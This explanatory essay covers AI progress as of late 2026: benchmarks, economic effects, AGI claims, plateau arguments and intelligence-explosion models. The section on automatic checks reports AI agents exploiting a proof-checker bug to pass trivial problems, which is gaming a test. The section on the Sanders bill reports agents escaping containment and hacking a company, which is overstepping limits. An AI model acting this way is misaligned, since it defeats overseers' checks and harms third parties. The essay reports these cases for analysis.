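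So the main obstacle on these games was memory, and developers already had a way to provide it. But this kind of memory lasts for only one game. The model's weights don't change, so Astra would start its hundredth game with nothing learned from the earlier ones. Epoch AI has tested for more lasting improvement by having models play a complicated board game, Earthborne Rangers, repeatedly. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that they learned from experience. That fits Patel's complaint that models learn a great deal within a session and then lose it, although the test came before Astra.

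The ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence against the view that AI always needs more experience than people. At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. But Astra had absorbed an enormous amount of text before its first game, so it may have recognised patterns that were new to most of the human players. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which most jobs don't.

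### Eleven tasks from an office

Epoch AI's staff gave models some of their own work to test how well they handle ordinary tasks. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The best two models, Astra and Fable 5.1, scored 65% on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). *The Epoch Brief* also reports that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of their attempts at its basic difficulty.

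A model that scores 65% may save an employee little or no time. If an article meets only two-thirds of its requirements, somebody has to find and fix the rest, which may take as long as writing the article. But the models are improving. When one of Epoch AI's researchers tried to automate his own job in February, AI failed every task. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that in November, newer models still fell short of the standard for employees.

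A model can be weak even in technical fields where one would expect it to be strong. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering.

### Why the economic effects are still modest

The economic figures for late 2026 are far less dramatic than the results in mathematics. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September, but American productivity grew at an ordinary rate. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, close to the average increase since the 1940s. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, although payrolls fell by 6,000 from the month before. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from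 May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month.

One explanation is that AI lacks breadth. Under the speed-up formula, a few tasks that AI can't do are enough to limit how much it speeds up a whole job. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work, because they favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks.

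The best evidence for this explanation comes from organisations that have every reason to adopt AI and know how to use it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour by September, up from less than one in June. Researchers near the top of the range each used over $7,000 worth of tokens a day. Yet OpenAI would have little need for these researchers if models could do the whole job. Epoch AI couldn't hand its own work over to AI either.

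Slow adoption must still explain a good deal elsewhere. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so the third-quarter productivity figures include only four weeks of it. Businesses also have to reorganise before they gain much from a new technology. The economist Paul David showed in 1990 that electric motors did not supply half of American factories' mechanical power until around 1920, although the country's first power stations had opened in the early 1880s. Productivity then rose quickly, as owners redesigned their factories around small motors instead of one large steam engine. A billion weekly users doesn't show that businesses have reorganised around AI in the same way, since someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user. Cost matters too, and Kan and colleagues argue that many tasks already don't justify paying for a model as expensive as Fable 5.2.

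The statistics could also be missing some of the effect. In the survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five employed Americans said AI does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. Suppose each of them saves 5% of their working time and uses it to produce more:

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

Output per hour would rise by 1%. Spread over three years, that would add about a third of a percentage point a year, which would be very hard to distinguish from normal variation. Some benefits never appear in the figures, such as free advice from a chatbot that saves someone an afternoon. But poor measurement can hide only fairly small effects, and the statistics would show it if AI had doubled the output of most offices.

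AI's lack of breadth therefore best explains why it has not replaced the people who use it most, while slow adoption probably explains why other businesses have gained so little from what it already does well. If slow adoption is the main constraint, the economic effects should keep growing for years even without better models, but if lack of breadth is the main constraint, they should depend much more on what the next models can do.

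### Has AGI arrived?

When OpenAI released Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, called this the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, speaking for himself, "I do think we're there". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

The society, which has its own research conference and journal, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. They include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. In Nils Nilsson's employment test, a machine has to do the jobs people are paid to do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks, of which a system should complete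 at least eight. No test is generally accepted, and several have not been tried on Astra.

Astra's published scores are very uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society also warns against crediting Astra with everything OpenAI's models have done. A stronger, unreleased model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium problem, in September, and Astra helped formalise and verify the proof.

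Researchers disagree partly because they want different things from AGI. Agüera y Arcas tells Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", since a language model can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to use the term AGI, says Astra lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. For someone who thinks human-level AI is enough, doing an expert's work faster would already be much of what matters. Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI in the workplace, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI".

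ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has it. Genewein and colleagues use a lower standard, the abilities of the median person. Astra's failures on Epoch AI's office tasks don't show that it falls below that standard, because the median person might also fail to design a good graphic or draft a research article. Morris and colleagues compare AI only with skilled people, so the same failures are evidence that Astra falls short on their scale.

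## Whether AI progress would level off near human ability

If AI stayed near the human level for decades, most of its effects would come from having a great many cheap, ordinary minds, but those effects would hardly have time to appear if it passed through that level in a year or two. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, who typically gave even odds of human-level machines by 2040 to 2050. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that, so they saw the human level as a stage, though possibly one lasting a generation. Surveys can't settle the matter, because experts disagree so much. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that people in the same organisations, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will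 arrive.

Progress could slow at any level, for instance because developers ran out of money. It would stop near the human level in particular only if something linked machine ability to human ability. Some such links are plausible: people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, people judge much of what the models produce, and the human brain may already be close to the best design that physics allows.

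### Learning from human examples

A language model starts by learning to predict text that people wrote, but imitation can make a model somewhat more capable than the people it imitates. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model only on chess games by players rated 1,000 or lower, and it played at about 1,500, which is still far below grandmaster level. Different players make different mistakes, so a model that picks the move most of them favour avoids many of those mistakes.

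Genewein and colleagues describe a deeper limit, the "abstraction barrier", proposed by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Current models are very good at absorbing and recombining concepts that people have already formed, but they may be unable to form new ones from raw observations. Suppose a developer trained a modern model on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that the model would work out general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

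That is probably right, but no person of that time could have done it either, because it took people centuries of experiments and many intermediate ideas. The example shows how much a mind depends on accumulated knowledge, but it isn't evidence that models are worse than individual people at adding to it. An AI also doesn't need new concepts to surpass the best human work, since the mathematical proofs of 2026 drew mostly on existing ones. If the barrier is real, AI might have to learn more from the physical world, and the speed of experiments would then limit its progress in science.

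Developers are also running out of human text. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the high-quality supply will run out later this decade. A model that trains repeatedly on its own unfiltered output tends to get worse, because it learns its own errors. It can do much better if something filters out the bad output.

DeepMind's Go programs show how this works. A neural network suggests promising moves, and a search program examines where they lead several moves ahead. The search usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion, so training pushes the network towards the search's choice. The improved network then guides a better search, and the result of each game shows which positions were winning. The version of AlphaGo that beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, in May 2017 had started from human games. These were useful, but they weren't necessary and didn't limit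 how well a program could play. In October DeepMind revealed a version that had learned only by playing itself, and it beat the May version in 89 games out of 100.

Developers now do something similar with language models in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has recently sped up, mainly in those two fields, and notes that it may not have sped up where answers are harder to check.

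In such fields people often have to be the judges. A judge who can't tell a very good legal strategy from a brilliant one can't reward the better one, and a model may learn to impress the judge instead of improving. This is part of what Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. Judging is often easier than doing, which makes the problem less severe. Someone who couldn't design an aeroplane can still see whether it flies. But some results take years to appear, and others depend so much on luck that one success proves little.

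Automatic checks can also fail. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. A stronger model is likely to find more such bugs, so developers have to improve their checks along with their models.

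These limits make a partial plateau more plausible than a general one. AI could become far better than people at tasks whose results a computer can check, while staying closer to the human level for some time at work that only people can judge.

### Limits on brains

Human brains stopped getting larger over generations long ago, and physics may be part of the reason. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the brain makes up 2% of a person's weight but uses 20% of the energy the body spends at rest. A larger brain needs longer connections, so signals take longer to cross it. Signals travel faster along thicker axons, the fibres that carry them, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and raises signal speed by only about 40%. A baby with a much larger head might also not fit through the birth canal.

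Smaller neurons would fit more closely together, but very thin axons are unreliable. They depend on protein gates that random heat can open, and in a thin enough axon one accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than 100 times a second. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin concludes that axons in the cortex are "pretty close to the physical limit". The brains of bees, octopuses, crows and mammals also use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, which suggests that evolution has little left to improve in that design.

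All of this concerns minds made of living cells, which have to fit in a head and run on food. Even for such minds, the human level depends partly on circumstances. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors could support 86 billion neurons only because they had learned to cook, which makes more of the calories in food available. If so, the size of the human brain reflects how many calories our ancestors could get from cooked food, and there is no reason to expect machines to stop at the same point.

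The brain's energy efficiency affects what machine intelligence costs. A brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate, it does about as much as an Nvidia H100 chip that draws 700 watts, which makes it 35 times more efficient. But a data centre with a gigawatt of power can run several hundred thousand such chips, and signals between them travel through optical fibre over a million times faster than in most axons. Engineers can also replace a chip's whole design, whereas evolution has to modify the brain it already has. These advantages give machines far more room to grow, though they don't show how to turn computing power into intelligence.

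### How long AI took to cross the human range

Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence places the "village idiot" right next to Einstein, which suggests that AI should pass from one to the other very quickly. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls finding this argument very convincing before he saw data from the researcher Katja Grace that suggested otherwise.

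*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) dates the first complete chess program to 1957, when it played like a beginner. In 2006, a program first got a higher rating than any person has ever had. Grace, who leads AI Impacts, found in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) that programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to beyond the best humans in Go. AI Impacts has done similar studies of English draughts, the video game StarCraft, the ImageNet test of image classification, and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

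Recent crossings have been much faster. When researchers created GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in 2023, experts in each field scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that models had passed the experts about a year later. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, the crossing took only months.

| Task | Range crossed | Time taken |
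|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to better than any human | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 21 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |
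| GPQA | Below expert to above expert | About 1 year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Near zero to better than the median successful player | Months |

The rows don't all cover the same share of the human range. On GPQA, the best model of 2023 had already beaten skilled people from other fields, who averaged 34%, so only the top of the range remained. Test designers also tend to choose questions just beyond the reach of current models, which makes progress through the human range look fast. The programs for diagnosing the eye disease took ten years to get through the range, even though they started close to the experts.

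Another reason for the difference is how quickly computing power was growing. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015), Grace estimates that a chess program gains 30 to 60 rating points each time its hardware doubles in power. The human range runs from about 800 points for a beginner to a record of 2,882. At 60 points per doubling, crossing it takes about 35 doublings:

(2,882 − 800) ÷ 60 ≈ 35

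Computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, or one doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, 35 doublings take about 60 years. Chess took only 49 years, partly because programming improved too. Effective compute for AI now grows about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings, and at that rate 35 doublings would take less than 11 years.

Modern AI may also gain more from each doubling. Using the correlation between brain size and intelligence, Grace estimated very roughly that doubling a human brain would add about 300 points. A system that improved that quickly would need only seven doublings, or about two years at today's pace. The estimate extrapolates a weak correlation far beyond the brain sizes anyone has measured, so it shows a possible outcome, not necessarily a likely one.

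Chess programs show no sign of a plateau near the level of the best human players. Between 1957 and 2006, the best program's rating rose by about 43 points a year. From 2006 to 2020, when programs could learn little from human play, it rose by about 47 points a year and reached 3,558. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the early ratings are uncertain and the later ones come from games between computers.

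### From narrow tasks to general ability

Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so chess results are weak evidence of whether AI would also pass people at running a business. Grace argued in 2015 that general AI might still follow the slow pattern. If it consisted of many narrow skills, each crossing the human range at its own time, its overall ability would rise gradually. With today's models, however, a single training run can improve many skills at once. The old game records are therefore better evidence that human ability is not a natural stopping point than of how fast general AI would pass it.

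General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* places groups of people on the same scale as AI models to estimate when AI passes each group. On technical and scientific tests, the best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in 2025. If the trend continues, they will match the top performers in October 2027, about five years after passing the average. A reader objected that average people and experts still have jobs. The lab agreed that the tests use closed-ended questions and that matching experts on them doesn't mean AI can replace experts at work.

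The lab's follow-up, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), separates different kinds of skill. By the end of August 2026, models had passed every human group on scientific questions, largely through breadth of recall, and were about level with skilled generalists on long practical tasks. They had probably passed average people but not experts on abstract puzzles, and the lab expects them to match experts by spring 2027. The data are sparse, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test and test-taker, and four of the lab's ten runs ranked the human groups differently.

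A projection of this kind can't rule out a plateau, because it assumes that the trend will continue. Its more useful finding is that progress did not slow as models passed one human group after another, although it should have if human examples were the main limit.

When AI reaches human level also depends on how reliable it has to be and how long it has to work. Margondai and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the tasks it can manage are about a quarter as long. Two more doublings would make up that difference, so AI would reach human level by the stricter standard about 14 months later. On an earlier test of research engineering, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice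 as high as the agents.

### Four routes past the human level

Genewein and colleagues see four routes from AGI to superintelligence, and developers could follow all of them at once. The most familiar is scaling, which means using larger models, more data and more computing power. In theory, a program with enough computing power could search through every possible explanation and plan. In practice, this is infeasible even in chess, where programs rely on learned judgement to ignore nearly all the possible moves. Such shortcuts can later limit a program if they lead it to ignore ideas it needs. Letting a current model think for longer also stops helping after a while. The cost of chips and energy, and the time chips spend moving data instead of calculating, could also bring scaling to an end.

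A new paradigm, such as a different design or way of learning, might remove some of these limits. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's frozen models are not enough even for AGI. Many researchers are trying to add continual learning and better memory, which may be enough. If not, progress could be delayed for years until someone finds a new idea, which nobody can predict.

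In the third route, many human-level AIs form a collective, which could be a market, a tightly coordinated group or a company like the one Patel imagined. This route doesn't require any single AI to improve.

The last route is recursive improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Genewein and colleagues divide it into three processes that resemble the ways humans became more capable. AI can improve the code and chips that later systems run on, much as genetic evolution improved the brain. It can produce proofs, tools and training data for later systems to learn from, as people do through culture. It can also divide up work and use the resources this frees to support more specialists. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food, even with the same books. In recent history, people have relied mostly on culture and specialisation because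 they could not redesign their brains, but AI developers can use all three processes.

Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. If AI could do the work, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would supply 18 times as many researchers in about 15 months, though they would still have to wait for experiments. Genewein and colleagues therefore suspect that the growing difficulty of research would be only a minor obstacle once AI can do research well.

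They conclude that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives". Even if individual models stopped improving, developers could make a collective more capable by running more copies at higher speeds. They cite an estimate of the AI population growing about 25-fold a year, which would multiply it by more than 15,000 in three years. A group that large could probably outperform any human organisation on work that it could divide up.

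This is a good argument that AI could do more work, but a weaker one that the work would be better, since near-identical copies may gain little from working together and some problems need one very good idea. A plateau in individual ability would therefore still matter.

AI could also stall near the human level by coincidence. Today's models are close to human ability in many fields, and spending on AI hardware can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for another decade. If money ran short before developers found a cheaper way to improve the models, progress could slow just as AI reached the human level. The slowdown would probably last only until better chips and algorithms made further progress affordable.

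### A plateau by choice

Governments could also stop AI near the human level on purpose. In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

The ban's threshold depends on a few words in the definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That would ban human-level AI too. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports a definition that covers AI that exceeds human ability or could plan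 and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. That version would allow AI that only matches human ability, unless it could destroy or disempower humanity. Both versions set the limit far below superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, which has to outperform whole research fields.

Either limit would be hard to apply to models that are far better than people at mathematics but worse at office work. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strongest against the "match or exceed" wording, because current models already match people at a broad range of tasks, though not all. Developers also can't know exactly what a model can do until they have trained it.

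Unlike a technical plateau, a legal one would stop only those who obeyed the law, and a later government could change it. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues doubt that governments can coordinate in this way, because countries that hold back risk losing ground to rivals. But they also think a serious accident could make further progress politically impossible even if it remained technically possible. The bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti.

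A limit on individual models might not limit groups of them. Sanders and Casar don't say in their summary whether a million linked copies would count as one system, though their test for disempowering humanity might cover them. The question is practical. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. None of those agents was a superintelligence by Genewein and colleagues' standard.

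## How fast progress would go if minds, or knowledge, are the constraint

Legal limits aside, the pace of progress after human-level AI depends on how much new knowledge comes from adding researchers and how much comes from having better ones. Economists were asking this question about human researchers long before AI could do research, and they have a standard equation for it.

### The equation for new ideas

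knowledge added per year = c × L^m × A^f

A is the knowledge that already exists, which economists usually measure by how much a country produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. L is research effort, roughly the number of researchers. The value of m is 1 if twice as many researchers find twice as much, and lower if some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent f describes how much past ideas help or hinder new ones, and the constant c covers everything else, including the researchers' ability.

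If f is 1, a fixed number of researchers can keep knowledge growing by the same percentage every year. If f is 0, they add the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If f is negative, they add less and less, because earlier researchers have already found the easy ideas. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage pace:

pace = c × L^m ÷ A^(1−f)

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, produced the estimate that chip-makers need 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep up the same pace. The 2017 version also covers the whole American economy, where research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s but productivity has grown no faster, so growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of 41. If m is 1, they put 1 − f at 3.4 for the economy and only 0.2 for chips.

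Growth per researcher fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but progress in chips was also much faster. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, while the economy's productivity grew by about 1.5%. Chip research therefore became only about 0.2% harder for each 1% of progress. A steep fall in growth per researcher doesn't prove that a field is running out of ideas, since it can also mean that many people are working through them quickly.

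### Adding researchers or improving them

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, set m at 0.75 and 1 − f at 2.4 for the economy. With those values, a research workforce that grows by 4% a year raises productivity by 1.25% a year. Making progress ten times faster would take about 21.5 times as much research effort:

10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5

A sudden arrival of human-level AI researchers could supply that, but the effect would wear off. If their number then stayed the same, ideas would get harder to find so quickly that after ten years the pace would be only 2.5 times normal:

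10 ÷ (1 + 2.4 × 0.125 × 10) = 2.5

The 0.125 is the starting pace of 12.5% a year. The decade would bring roughly 46 years' worth of ordinary progress. The tenfold pace would last only if the number of researchers kept growing by 40% a year.

Smarter researchers would raise c instead of L. A tenfold rise in c has the same effect as a 21.5-fold rise in L, and wears off in the same way, so no one could tell from the pace of progress alone which had happened. Economists have the same problem with human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent duplication among researchers is really a fall in average ability, because the most able people were already doing research when the profession expanded. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, which combines the number of researchers with their ability.

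Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in equations of this kind enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. A 1999 chess match gives his view some support. Garry Kasparov beat "the world", tens of thousands of people who voted on each move after four strong players had suggested options. However, voting is a poor way to combine people's ideas, and a better-organised crowd might have done better.

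The form of the equation matters even more when research effort grows enormously. If effort rose ten-million-fold, with m at 0.75, progress would at first be about 178,000 times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe an alternative, suggested by Trammell, in which the pace depends on the logarithm of research effort. Both versions give the same effect for adding a few researchers today, but in the second, a ten-million-fold increase makes progress only about 13 times faster. Henrich's model of craft skills also uses a logarithm. Research effort has never grown by anything like this much, so past data can't show which version is right.

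### When software progress would run away

AI research is unusual because its product can do more of the research. Suppose AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, and let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in step with A:

pace = c × A^m ÷ A^(1−f)

The pace increases over time if m is greater than 1 − f. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = m ÷ (1 − f), which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement adds more than enough research input to keep up the pace, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. The values for the whole economy give an r of about 0.3, far too low for progress to accelerate. For chips r would be 5, though no chip has been able to design its successor alone.

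Many inventions feed back into their own development without causing an explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959 that saved researchers, including those designing the next photocopier, trips to the library. The gain was tiny and the feedback died out almost at once.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for several kinds of AI software. The table compares two of their results with Tadepalli's and with an estimate for chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The last column shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take compared with the one before, if AI researchers never duplicated each other's work.

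| Software | Central estimate of r | Range | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| AI on fixed tasks (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |
| Chess programs (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |

How far r is above 1 matters a great deal. If the first doubling took six months and r stayed at 1.89, the doublings would speed up so quickly that efficiency would, in theory, become infinite in less than two years. If r stayed at 1.07, this would take more than eleven years. Physical limits would stop the process well before then in either case, but people would have much more time to react at the lower value.

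Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

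These estimates depend on poor data. Tadepalli's figure comes from dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by that of research staff, about 2.4-fold:

ln 2.5 ÷ ln 2.4 ≈ 1.05

(His unrounded inputs give 1.07.) If efficiency has instead improved threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, r is nearly 1.3. But AI companies also gave their researchers far more computing power for experiments over the same period. If some of the improvement came from that, counting only staff overstates r.

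Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may have come from better training data, or from a handful of changes that help more as training runs grow. A runaway in software alone requires progress to continue on a fixed set of chips, and progress from either source might not.

### Why copies and ability both have to improve

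Tadepalli replaces the single r with two conditions. AI has to become more efficient, so that the same chips can do more research, and it has to become able to do more of the tasks that research involves. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, as in the speed-up formula for bottleneck tasks. If only the range of tasks grows, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

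He estimates how quickly AI is taking over research tasks by using the length of software task that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the task lengths in that test that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs a person. On this measure, the return on research is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, so he expects efficiency to be the more likely obstacle.

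He then drew values for all the uncertain quantities 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this share is not the probability of a runaway, because it depends on the ranges he chose to reflect the published evidence. More usefully, the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, and all the other quantities together account for 24%.

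This is a better model for the dispute over copies and ability, because a million copies can't make up for a task that none of them can do. But within any one task, Tadepalli treats doing it brilliantly as equivalent to doing it adequately at low cost. If some research tasks need an exceptional idea, his model has the same problem within those tasks that he found in the standard equation. He also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

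Chan and colleagues report that runaway AI progress from software improvements alone appears impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is more plausible if researchers can learn enough from small experiments, but nobody knows whether they can. Training runs also take three months or more, though developers can improve an existing model in the meantime. And such a runaway can't begin until AI does research well, which the models in Epoch AI's research-automation test did not.

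Simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* suggest that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times faster than now and might be more than ten times faster. Forethought doesn't expect it to be 30 times faster without a major new paradigm, and tells readers not to trust the exact numbers.

### A century of technology in a decade

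MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same reasoning to technology as a whole. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year, while they estimate that AI research effort grows at least 25-fold a year. AI's contribution is small at first, but once it equals the human contribution, total effort would begin to grow at close to AI's rate.

By their equation, a century of progress in ten years would require a first jump of 21.5-fold and then growth of 40% a year:

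21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and software progress does not run away. Better algorithms and more chips still increase AI research effort fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade, which is enough for more than 300 years of ordinary progress. They conclude that a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely unless governments or companies agree to slow down.

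In one thought experiment, the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times faster. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People still think and hold meetings at their usual speed.

Research needs laboratories, equipment and time as well as thinking, so MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that thinking makes up 70% of the input and physical resources 30%. They find that a tenfold pace would then need a further 3.7-fold increase in thinking at the start. To be cautious, they assume it would need a 10,000-fold increase over the decade instead of 620-fold. The increase in their conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger than that.

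Their equation lets extra thinking make up for missing experiments without limit, though at a falling rate, while the formula for bottleneck tasks caps how much it can help. If experiments take up 30% of a project's time and nothing can speed them up, the project can never go more than about 3.3 times faster, no matter how many AIs work on the rest. The choice between these two assumptions affects the predicted speed of progress far more than whether AI research effort grows fivefold or 25-fold a year.

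MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that, with so much thinking available, researchers could design each experiment to reveal as much as possible, get more from old data and use simulations in fields such as materials science. They add that large profits would attract investment in laboratories and eventually in robots to run them. These points make a hard limit of 3.3 too pessimistic for most fields. But a simulation can be no better than what people already know about the thing it simulates, and a trial of whether a drug prevents dementia would still take years.

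They also argue that slow fields don't set the average, so great advances in mathematics and computer science could amount to a century of progress even if medicine stood still. That depends on how much weight each field gets. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* imagines an economy that produces only essays and buildings. Making writing 100 times faster might only double the economy, because essays can't replace buildings. The essay adds that long-run growth per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, despite electricity, computers and the internet. None of those inventions could do research by itself, so the historical record is a less useful guide to AI.

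### Slow contact with the world

Other forecasters think that knowledge comes mostly from trying things out, and that cleverer minds can do little to speed this up. Chollet's *The Singularity is not coming* (2012) is one of the earliest versions of this argument about AI. He claims that science has advanced linearly even though its resources have grown exponentially, because the first people in a field make the best discoveries, leaving lesser ones for those who follow.

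He illustrated this with a simulation, which he told readers to treat as something from "a random blog". It contained 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and difficulty. Researchers arrived one after another and chose the best discoveries they could make with a fixed amount of effort. The first gained 801 points on average, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concluded that progress gets exponentially harder and that a self-improving AI with fixed resources would soon stagnate. But an exponential decline is a fall by the same proportion each time, whereas his scores fall first by 61% and then by 21%. In effect he is claiming that r is below 1, and a simulation with invented discoveries is no evidence about the r of AI research.

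Chollet makes a stronger point in a podcast clip, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He accepts that a system can improve itself, but says that improving one part usually makes another part the bottleneck. Tadepalli's two conditions are an example of this. They also show that the process can continue if the bottleneck improves fast enough too.

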